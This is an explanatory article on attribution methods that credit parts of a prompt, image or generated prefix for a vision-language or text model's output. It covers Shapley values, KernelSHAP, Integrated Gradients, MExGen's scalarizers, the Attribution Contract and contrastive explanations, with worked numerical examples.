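# Attributing the outputs of vision-language and text generation models to image regions and words

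## What an attribution score is and how the Shapley value assigns one

Attribution methods give each part of a model's input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. The parts may be words, sentences, pixels or image regions. Researchers first developed these methods for classifiers, which output a single label, and later extended them to models that generate text and to vision-language models, which take images and text together as input.

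One family of attribution methods bases its calculations on cooperative game theory, which studies how players create value together and how they might divide it. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the value in 1953, according to Hart (2008) in *Shapley Value*. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, uses the rule to split a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the field. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the same idea to individual classifier outputs some decades later, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The rule became a standard tool after Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

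When a vision-language model is shown a yellow banana and correctly answers "yellow" to the question "What colour is the banana?", it may have relied on the image or on the word "banana". *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can answer "yellow" even for bananas that are plainly not yellow. "Yellow" is the model's language prior, the answer it would favour from the text alone. Checking whether an answer is correct therefore doesn't show which image regions and words produced it.

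### How the picture and the question reach the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding vector, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers that repeatedly mix information between positions. To handle an image, the model usually cuts it into small square patches. An image encoder converts the patches into vectors of the same length as the word embeddings, which are added to the sequence alongside the question. The layers then process the image vectors in much the same way as the word vectors. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues note that one image can fill more than a thousand positions.

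The part that writes is an autoregressive decoder. Given the sequence so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to an input x is therefore a product of one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

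The tokens a model has already written, called the generated prefix, are also part of its input. If the model writes "The banana is green", its input when it generates "green" includes "The banana is" along with the photograph and the question. Some of the credit for "green" may therefore belong to the prefix. A one-word answer has no generated prefix, and neither does the output of an encoder such as CLIP, which only scores how well an image and a caption match.

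### Four choices behind every score

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds that 26 explanation methods share the same basic procedure of removing parts of the input and recording how the model responds. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the measurements as scores. Images and text don't come already divided into parts, so we must first decide how to divide them.

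That decision fixes the players, which are the parts of the input that can receive a score. The photograph could supply a thousand patches, sixteen patches, or a single region, such as the outlined banana. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) matches the number of patches to the length of the text, which gives 16 patches for most of its samples. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues merge neighbouring patches into larger units and, in the text, treat only the question's tokens as players. They always keep the instruction about how to answer in the input, so it cannot receive a score, however much it affects the output.

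The removal rule defines what "taken away" means. A network needs some input at every position, so something has to replace the missing part. Parcalabescu and Frank set the pixels of a patch to zero and swap words for a special mask token. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead block attention, so that no other position can use information from the removed one. Covert and colleagues list many more rules, including grey pixels, fill-ins from a generative model, and averages over values drawn from a dataset. They also list blurring, but don't count it as full removal because a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible.

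A coalition is the subset of players left in the input, and the value function v assigns it one number read from the model. For the banana, the probability of "green" is an obvious candidate. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use a less obvious one. They measure how far a coalition moves the model's answer probabilities toward those it would give from the text alone. In their game a high positive score marks a pull toward the language prior, so a patch that supports the answer "green" would tend to score negative. A reader who does not know the value function can get the meaning of a heat map exactly backwards. (And for a response of several sentences, no single number is the obvious one to read off.)

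The last step is to reduce the values of the 2ᵈ possible coalitions of d players to d scores, one per player. The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes each player i alone from the full input and scores it by the drop in value, v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the set of all players. The Shapley value instead uses the values of all the coalitions.

### The Shapley value

Put the players in a random order and let them enter one at a time. Each entrant changes v by some amount, its marginal contribution, which depends on who has already entered. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. The same thing as a sum over coalitions is

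φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can line up in |S|! ways, the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are d! orders in all.

The case for this average over others rests on four axioms.

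- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the whole effect: Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. In machine learning the usual name is completeness.
- **Symmetry.** Players with identical effects get identical scores. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- **Dummy.** A player that never changes anything gets zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
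- **Additivity.** Scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all of these axioms. His original list, given in the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, has only three axioms. It doesn't need a separate dummy axiom because its efficiency axiom already covers players who contribute nothing.

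Now the banana. Let the players be I, the image region that shows the banana, C, the word "colour", and B, the word "banana". Everything else stays fixed. Let v be the rise in the probability of "green" above its level when all three are missing, and suppose the model gives these values:

| Coalition | none | I | C | B | I, C | I, B | C, B | I, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

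The region has some effect on its own, and so does the word "colour", which makes any colour term more likely. Their combined effect is far larger than the sum of their separate effects. The word "banana" helps only when both of the others are present. The three players can enter in six orders, and each row below shows what every player adds when it enters in one of those orders.

| Order of entry | I adds | C adds | B adds |
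|---|---|---|---|
| I, C, B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| I, B, C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, I, B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, B, I | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, I, C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, C, I | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.483 | 0.283 | 0.033 |

Every row sums to 0.80 because adding all the players always raises v from 0 to 0.80. The averages therefore also sum to 0.80.

Leave-one-out gives different scores. Removing I from the full input leaves 0.10, a drop of 0.70. Removing C leaves 0.30, a drop of 0.50, and removing B leaves 0.70, a drop of 0.10. These scores sum to 1.30, although the total effect was 0.80.

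Splitting v into pieces according to which players must be present shows where the extra 0.50 comes from. I adds 0.30 alone and C adds 0.10 alone. Another 0.30 appears only when I and C are both present, and the last 0.10 only when all three players are. Leave-one-out credits each joint piece in full to every player it depends on, since removing any one of them removes the whole piece. It counts the joint 0.30 twice and the joint 0.10 three times, which overcounts by 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The Shapley value splits each piece equally among the players it depends on, so I gets 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.033 = 0.483.

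The uniqueness proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, relies on the same decomposition. Any value function is a weighted sum of such pieces. Within each piece, the dummy axiom assigns zero to players the piece does not depend on, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among the rest. By additivity, each player's score is the sum of its shares from the weighted pieces, so only one set of scores satisfies all four axioms.

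Leave-one-out is still a reasonable method. Covert and colleagues point out that it satisfies symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity, and fails only efficiency. For someone who wants to know what would happen if only the word "colour" were removed, the right number is the leave-one-out score of 0.50 rather than the Shapley value of 0.283. Leave-one-out does worse when inputs are redundant. If the photograph showed two green bananas and either one sufficed for the answer, removing one at a time would change nothing, so both would score zero. The Shapley value would give each banana half the credit.

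### KernelSHAP

Going through all the coalitions is hopeless beyond about twenty players, so in practice people estimate. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP does it by regression. Write each coalition as a row of zeros and ones, with zᵢ = 1 if player i is present, and try to predict v by simple addition:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

The fit chooses the φ's that minimise the squared error [v(S) − g(z)]², summed over coalitions with the weight

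π(S) = (d − 1) / [ m × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where m is the number of different coalitions of the same size as S. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. The software handles those two as exact conditions: φ₀ must equal v(∅), and the scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every coalition in the regression, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

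The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, where one player's effect is easiest to see. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine has weight 1/10, and a coalition of five has weight 1/700.

With three players, all six remaining coalitions have the same weight, 1/3, so the banana example can be solved by hand. Substituting the adding-up condition into the errors for the two-player coalitions shows that the fit pulls each score toward two targets, the player's value on its own and its leave-one-out score. For I these are 0.30 and 0.70, with midpoint 0.50. The midpoints for C and B are 0.30 and 0.05. The three midpoints sum to 0.85, which is 0.05 over the required total, so least squares subtracts a third of the excess from each. The results are the same scores as before, 0.483 for I, 0.283 for C and 0.033 for B.

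For larger inputs, KernelSHAP samples coalitions, runs the model once on each, and fits the regression to the sample. The estimate depends on which coalitions were sampled, and a good estimate for a single answer can take thousands of model runs.

### Gradients, attention and local surrogates

Gradient methods skip removal and use calculus. The gradient of the output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number moves slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all inputs at once. The trouble is flat regions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated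 Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The scores satisfy completeness, Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′). In the flat example, with baseline 0, x now receives the full score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for pictures and a vector of zeros for a word's embedding, and they say the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

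The baseline in Integrated Gradients plays the same role as the removal rule in other methods, and it matters as much. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input one half if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives everything to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0). Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also give different scores for the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole effect to the first input, while the Shapley value assigns half to each. Both sets of scores are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

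Attention weights, which the model has already computed, are the proportions in which a position draws on the others at each layer. These proportions sum to one whatever the model answers, so they are not shares of any output value, even though a large one looks like a large contribution. Parcalabescu and Frank reject them as a way to divide an output into contributions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite several studies that cast doubt on attention as an explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output value and redistributes it backward one layer at a time, keeping the total the same at every layer, so the scores at the input sum to the output. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, its weakness is that two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different scores, because the scores depend on how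 the network is implemented.

Local surrogates approximate the model near one input with something simple enough to read. The best known, LIME, switches parts of the input off at random, records the model's outputs and fits a linear function whose coefficients serve as scores. For images, in Lundberg and Lee's description, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and an absent patch takes the average colour of its neighbours. The fit gives more weight to samples close to the original input and penalises complicated explanations. LIME is closely related to KernelSHAP but sets its weights by rule of thumb. Parcalabescu and Frank warn that LIME's results can vary widely with the size of the neighbourhood. Covert and colleagues show how much the scores depend on the weights. Without a penalty, the regression returns the leave-one-out scores if it counts only the full coalition and those that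 lack one player, and the Banzhaf value if it weights all coalitions equally. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over coalitions instead of orders. For the banana example, it gives scores of 0.475, 0.275 and 0.025, which sum to 0.775 and so narrowly fail to satisfy completeness.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Suppose the software colours the banana region red and leaves the rest of the photograph grey. The result looks plausible because a person would look at the banana too. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would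 make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness to the user as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell by inspection whether the scores matched the model's processing would not need the scores. An odd-looking heat map is also hard to interpret. If the model answers "green" and the highest score falls on the table under the banana, the method may have failed, or the model may really have used the table. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the altered images used in the test may have been so unnatural that the model's outputs on them mean little. They could not find an empirical test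 that distinguished these cases, so they turned to axioms.

Stability is how little the scores change when someone repeats the computation or varies something irrelevant. Any method that samples coalitions can give different scores on each run. For small changes to the input, Sarpong and Commey give a formal version of stability, in which some constant L satisfies ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all pairs of inputs, so that nearby inputs get nearby scores. This bound suits images better than text, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a word can only be replaced with a different word.

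Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common working assumption that when a model gives similar outputs for two similar inputs, large differences between the explanations are evidence against faithfulness. Similar explanations do not show that a method is faithful, however. A method that gave the top score to the first word of every question would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will prove faithful in every case, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

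## Choosing what to explain when the output is a text

A classifier computes one number for each label, so an attribution method can use the number for the label the classifier chose. In the banana example, the answer was the single word "green", and its probability served as the value function. If the model instead writes "The banana is green, so it probably isn't ripe yet," it computes a separate set of probabilities for every token. Applying an attribution method then requires first reducing this output to one number v(S) for each coalition S. The ways of doing so need different access to the model, and they often rank the same words differently.

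### Scoring a single token

The most direct choice is to explain one token and ignore the rest. Write x_S for the input with only the players in S left in, and yₜ for the token at position t. The value function is then

v(S) = log p(yₜ | x_S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

It measures how strongly the remaining input supports that token, given what the model had already written. Some researchers leave out the logarithm. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses the plain probability of each output token, with retrieved documents as the players, so every document gets a separate score for every token of the answer. Others use the logit z, the raw number the network computes for a token before the software converts all the logits into probabilities:

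log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp z(w)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. All three versions need access to the model's internal numbers and not just its text.

Someone also has to choose which token to explain. In "The banana is green", the word "is" follows from grammar, so a heat map for it would show little about the photograph. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, hold that a token merits an explanation only if some earlier tokens strongly influence it, which often rules out function words. They leave the choice to people. They also note that chat software, unlike a classifier, often samples the next token at random from the model's probabilities, so a different random seed can produce a different token and a different explanation. One remedy they suggest is to explain the probabilities of all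 the likely candidates, not just the sampled token.

### Scoring the original response again

To explain a whole response, one can keep its text fixed and measure how probable it remains as parts of the input disappear:

v(S) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x_S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In fixed-response scoring, the software feeds the model the reduced input followed by the original response and reads off the probability of each response token in turn, so the model generates no new text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the target function in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, whenever the user supplies a response to explain.

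Because the value function is a sum over tokens, additivity makes a feature's Shapley value for the whole response equal to the sum of its Shapley values for the individual tokens. This sum can hide large effects that cancel out. Miglani and colleagues give a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, which breaks off at "His personal interests include", and explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scores 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to only −0.07, although the city has the largest effect of any feature on both golf and hiking. The occupation scores 0.76, −0.20 and 0.03, a total of 0.59. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that Dave's job influenced the response and that his city had almost no effect.

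Keeping the text fixed causes a second difficulty, because the model uses the earlier part of the response when it scores the later part. In "The banana is green, and green bananas are unripe," the second "green" is easy to predict from the first, even without the photograph. The photograph therefore gets credit for the first "green" and very little for the second. Longer responses give the model more earlier text to rely on. The model may also never have given this response to the reduced input. The score measures the loss of support for a particular text, not what the model would have written instead.

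Limited access to token probabilities can also be a practical obstacle. A response that is likely given the full input can become very unlikely when part of the input is removed, so an interface that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may omit the ones this method needs.

### Comparing the original response with a new one

Many commercial models return only text. In that case the remaining option is to let the model answer the reduced input afresh and compare the two responses:

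v(S) = sim( r(x_S), r(x) )

where r(x) is the response to the full input and sim is some measure of similarity. *TokenSHAP* (2024) represents each response as a list of word frequencies in which rare words count for more, a scheme called TF-IDF, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 when two responses use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none.

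Comparing the generated responses comes closest to what a user would see if part of the input were missing, but it can miss some changes in probability and magnify others. In the banana example, removing the word "banana" lowered the probability of "green" by 0.10 but still left it at 0.70 or more. A model that always writes the most likely token would answer "green" both times, so the similarity would be 1 and the removal would appear to have no effect. In other cases, a tiny change in probability can change the first word, and everything after it may then differ too. If the software samples at random, even two responses to the full input may differ.

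Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar meaning. With plain word counts, "The banana is green" has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its contradiction, "The banana is not green", but only 0.50 with the one-word answer "Green", which agrees with it.

Text embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a passage, often do no better, though they should. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to the negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. In a larger set of sentence pairs, the result depended on how good the paraphrase was. Where people had rated two sentences as roughly equivalent, the negation was closer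 than the other sentence in about 52% of cases. For the pairs that people rated most similar, the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases.

The problem is worse in long passages because one small word has less effect on the cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about grant funding in which changing "may" to "may very well" lowered the cosine to 0.96, while negating one version left it at 0.98. If removing a paragraph from the input reversed the model's conclusion in this way, the paragraph would get a leave-one-out score of about 0.02.

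Another language model could judge the new response, since it would presumably notice a "not". But *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit for an answer among the web pages behind it, reports that judges can give different scores to regenerated answers with much the same meaning. Its method avoids regeneration. A language model splits the displayed answer into key points and rates how well each page supports each point, and the software computes the Shapley values from those ratings. The scores are steadier, but they measure whether a page supports the answer, and a page can support an answer that the model took from somewhere else.

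### MExGen

The most systematic comparison of these choices comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their framework, MExGen, explains responses based on a long document, such as a summary of a news article. They call a function that turns an output text into a number a scalarizer, and they test six. One of them, Log Prob, is fixed-response scoring divided by the number of tokens in the response, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. The other five need only text:

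- **Sim** is the cosine between embeddings of the new and the original response.
- **BERT** is BERTScore, which matches the individual tokens of the two responses by their embeddings and measures how well they fit.
- **BART** is the probability that a second, smaller model would write the original response after reading the new one.
- **SUMM** is nearly the same, with a summarization model in that role.
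- **Log NLI** uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It is the natural candidate for catching a reversed meaning, since no sentence implies its own negation.

A diagram in the paper shows the idea with a short passage about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. When the passage includes the relevant sentence, the model answers that she was born and raised in Houston, and the scalarizer gives this answer 1.0. Without that sentence, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01. When only the words "and raised" are removed, the model answers that she was born in Houston. This answers the question just as well but scores 0.4, because a scalarizer measures distance from the original wording, including differences that don't matter to the user's question.

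The other half of MExGen deals with length. An article may have a hundred phrases, and every coalition costs a run of the model, so the software works from coarse to fine. It first scores whole sentences. Then it rescales the scores ξ to run from −1 to 1,

ψₛ = 2 (ξₛ − min ξ) / (max ξ − min ξ) − 1

and splits a sentence into phrases or words only if its ψ reaches a threshold and is among the k largest. For the smallest summarization model the threshold was about 1/3 and k was 3. An article of twenty sentences with five phrases each would then have at most 17 sentences and 15 phrases to score in the second round instead of 100 phrases. The saving carries a risk. Two sentences that state the same fact may both score low, like the two green bananas under leave-one-out, and then the procedure splits neither.

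Monteiro Paes and colleagues score units with three methods for which the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units. The simplest is leave-one-out. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes at most two or three units at a time and runs the model five to ten times per unit, whereas standard LIME takes thousands of samples regardless of length. L-SHAP, a restricted Shapley value, scores a unit by averaging its marginal contributions over removals of up to two of its near neighbours. It assumes that distant parts of the text interact little.

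#### How the explanations did in automated tests

The tests used news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail for summarization, and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, with 500 or 1,000 examples for each pairing of model and dataset. For each explanation, the software removed the highest-scoring units first, up to 20% of the text, and recorded how far the chosen scalarizer's value fell. The area under the resulting curve is larger when an explanation ranks the influential units at the top. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted to explain whole responses.

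| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
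| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen scores highest in seven of the eight rows, sometimes by a wide margin. The choice among its three scoring methods matters much less, with leave-one-out never more than 2.5 points behind the best. This is partly because, for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three variants pick sentences by leave-one-out and differ only in how they score the smaller pieces. PartitionSHAP also divides the text differently, so its lower scores may be due as much to its choice of units as to how it scores them. The comparison with Captum's version of LIME is cleaner because it used the same units and number of model runs, and MExGen's C-LIME clearly beat it on the one pairing where both could run.

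The same scalarizer both produced and graded the explanations in this table. This favours no method over another, but we can't tell from the numbers which scalarizer is right. To test this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues produced explanations with one scalarizer and graded them with another. An explanation generally did best when the two matched. They recommend Log Prob wherever the probabilities are available, because it did well whichever scalarizer was used for grading.

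They also compared the rankings directly, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For DistilBART on XSUM, the BART and SUMM rankings correlated at 0.95 and the Sim and BERT rankings at 0.91. The Log Prob ranking correlated with those of the five text-only scalarizers at only 0.43 to 0.58, and at 0.44 to 0.47 for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. Someone who has only text to work with can therefore expect a ranking noticeably different from the Log Prob one. The paper describes some text-only explanations as close to those from log-probabilities, which is a generous description of a correlation of 0.58.

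Another test compared MExGen with the model's own ranking of its inputs. The prompt repeated the model's summary, numbered the parts of the article and asked the model to list the most important ones in order. On XSUM, Granite-3.3-8B's ranking scored 9.5, against 19.0 for L-SHAP with Log Prob. The ranking from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer on CNN/Daily Mail, where it scored 13.5, level with leave-one-out and just behind C-LIME at 14.1.

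#### How people judged them

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then asked 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare pairs of explanations, shown as highlighting on ten XSUM articles that DistilBART had summarised. Asked which one better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose BERT and 35% chose Log Prob. They also preferred BERT, by 64% to 31%. C-LIME beat L-SHAP on both questions, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated tests. The preprint of the same paper (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds two comparisons that found no significant preference. Participants did not significantly favour C-LIME over PartitionSHAP, and 56% preferred the finer highlighting to whole sentences, which was not enough to rule out chance.

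The success of BERT seems too weak a basis for the paper's suggestion that text-only access may sometimes be no disadvantage. The participants could not see what the model had relied on, so they were rating plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using such ratings as evidence of faithfulness applies. The paper itself lists as a limitation that the study measured perception. Perceptions also depend on the choice of players. In a later study, *CafGa* (Boyle et al., 2025), participants found explanations more useful when users could divide the text into segments themselves than when MExGen or PartitionSHAP did it.

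### The Attribution Contract

MExGen can assign scores only to the article, while other tools can also score the words the model has already written. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that scores have no definite meaning until the analyst has specified which parts can receive them and made four related choices. Nguyen calls the full set of choices an Attribution Contract. Its five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE, are the score (the number read from the model), the conditioning (whatever stays fixed), the output to be explained, the process by which the model generates text, and the eligible features (the parts that can receive a score). In cooperative game terms, the score and the output together make up the value function, and the eligible features are the players. The analyst always needs to specify the conditioning for a text generator,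 but seldom for a classifier.

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If an analyst asks where "noir" came from and both the prompt and the generated prefix can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the prefix stays in the input but cannot receive credit, the credit goes to "black". The analyst can also explain the whole French sentence at once, giving credit only to the prompt, which is fixed-response scoring again. All three analyses use the same model, prompt and attribution method.

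None of these results is wrong, but it is an error to use the result from the first setup to answer the question behind the second. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose someone investigates a summary that contains an invented fact. They run an attribution method on the false word, see that the preceding words of the summary get nearly all the credit and the source document very little, and conclude that the document had nothing to do with the false word. The scores don't support that conclusion, because they show only what helped to predict the word at that moment, and a passage in the document may have led the model to write the preceding words.

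Fixing the prefix doesn't capture that indirect effect either. As Nguyen notes, the scores then add up to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, not its whole effect. If "dog" led the model to write "chien", and "chien" made the masculine "noir" more likely than the feminine "noire", then "dog" gets no credit for its part in the masculine ending.

#### How much the choice matters

Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The prompts were 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of questions with short answers. The model wrote up to 16 tokens in reply to each, always choosing the most likely token. When every token was eligible, the absolute values of the scores were divided as follows.

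| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Template tokens that mark the structure of the chat | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Much of the template's share went to the marker at the start of the input, which carries no content but tends to attract attention in language models. Excluding the template, about 45% of the rest went to the model's own words and about 39% to the question.

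Nguyen then made the prefix ineligible by giving it the same values in the baseline as in the real input, so that Integrated Gradients assigned it exactly zero. This changed the order of the prompt tokens, which would have stayed the same if only the prefix's share had been removed. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two lists of the top five tokens had 56% in common on average.

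Changing the score while keeping the target token had a similar effect. The rankings for the logit and the probability correlated at 0.62, those for the logit and the log-probability at 0.57, and those for the log-probability and the probability at 0.47. The last figure is surprising at first, since a token with a higher probability always has a higher log-probability. But the attribution depends on gradients:

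∇ log p(y) = ∇z(y) − Σ p(w) ∇z(w)

∇ p(y) = p(y) × ∇ log p(y)

The log-probability of "green" rises when its own logit rises or when the logits of its competitors fall, whereas the logit doesn't depend on the competitors' logits. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by p(y), so at a single point both gradients rank the inputs the same way. Integrated Gradients, however, sums gradients along a path on which p(y) changes, so explaining the probability gives more weight to the stretches where p(y) is high. The choice also affects removal methods. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to the probability and 2.3 to its natural logarithm, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4 and 0.7, so the second change is larger in probability but smaller in log-probability.

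These figures come from one attribution method, one small text-only model and answers of at most 16 tokens. A longer answer has a longer prefix, which could well take a larger share, but the experiment doesn't show how much larger. The shares are also not fractions of the model's output, because they ignore signs and because Integrated Gradients does not satisfy completeness on this model, as a separate experiment on the model's expert routing found. The experiment does show that two analysts can use the same method on the same answer and disagree about half of the five most important words only because they explained different quantities. Nguyen doesn't say which contract to use, since that depends on what the analyst wants to know.

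### Why this token and not that one

The French example suggests making the question more specific by asking why the model chose one word over another. Asking why it wrote "noir" and not "blanc" should lead to the word "black". Asking why it wrote "noir" and not "noire" should lead to "chien", since the adjective has to agree with the noun. Explaining "noir" on its own mixes these two reasons with the reasons for an adjective to appear there at all.

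Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, built this idea into three existing attribution methods. The analyst names a foil, a token that the model could have produced but didn't, and explains the difference between the two:

v(S) = z(target | x_S) − z(foil | x_S)

When scores are additive, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's, which is how *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines it. A contrastive target also removes the need to choose between logits and log-probabilities, an advantage that bears on Nguyen's measurements. The two log-probabilities contain the same term, log Σ exp z(w), which cancels in the subtraction, so their difference equals the difference between the logits.

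Made-up numbers for the banana show what the subtraction does. Suppose the model answers "green", the foil is "yellow", and removing each part of the input changes the two logits like this:

| Part removed | Fall in "green" | Fall in "yellow" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image region with the banana | 2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Word "colour" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Word "banana" | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

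The word "colour" matters most when we explain "green" alone. But it supports every colour equally, so it doesn't affect the choice of "green" over "yellow". The image region matters most to that choice, because removing it makes "green" less likely and "yellow" more likely. The word "banana" favours "yellow" because of the language prior, even though its score for "green" alone is slightly positive.

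Yin and Neubig give the example of the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". An ordinary gradient explanation gives the most credit to the last word, "from", because "from" must be followed by a verb ending in "-ing". "Dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

A larger test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". An earlier word, here "teenagers", determines which version is correct. Across twelve kinds of pair and two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally identified this word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the earlier word and the target. The test assumes that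 the model relies on the word that determines the grammar, so a poor result could mean that the explanation is bad or that the model relied on something else.

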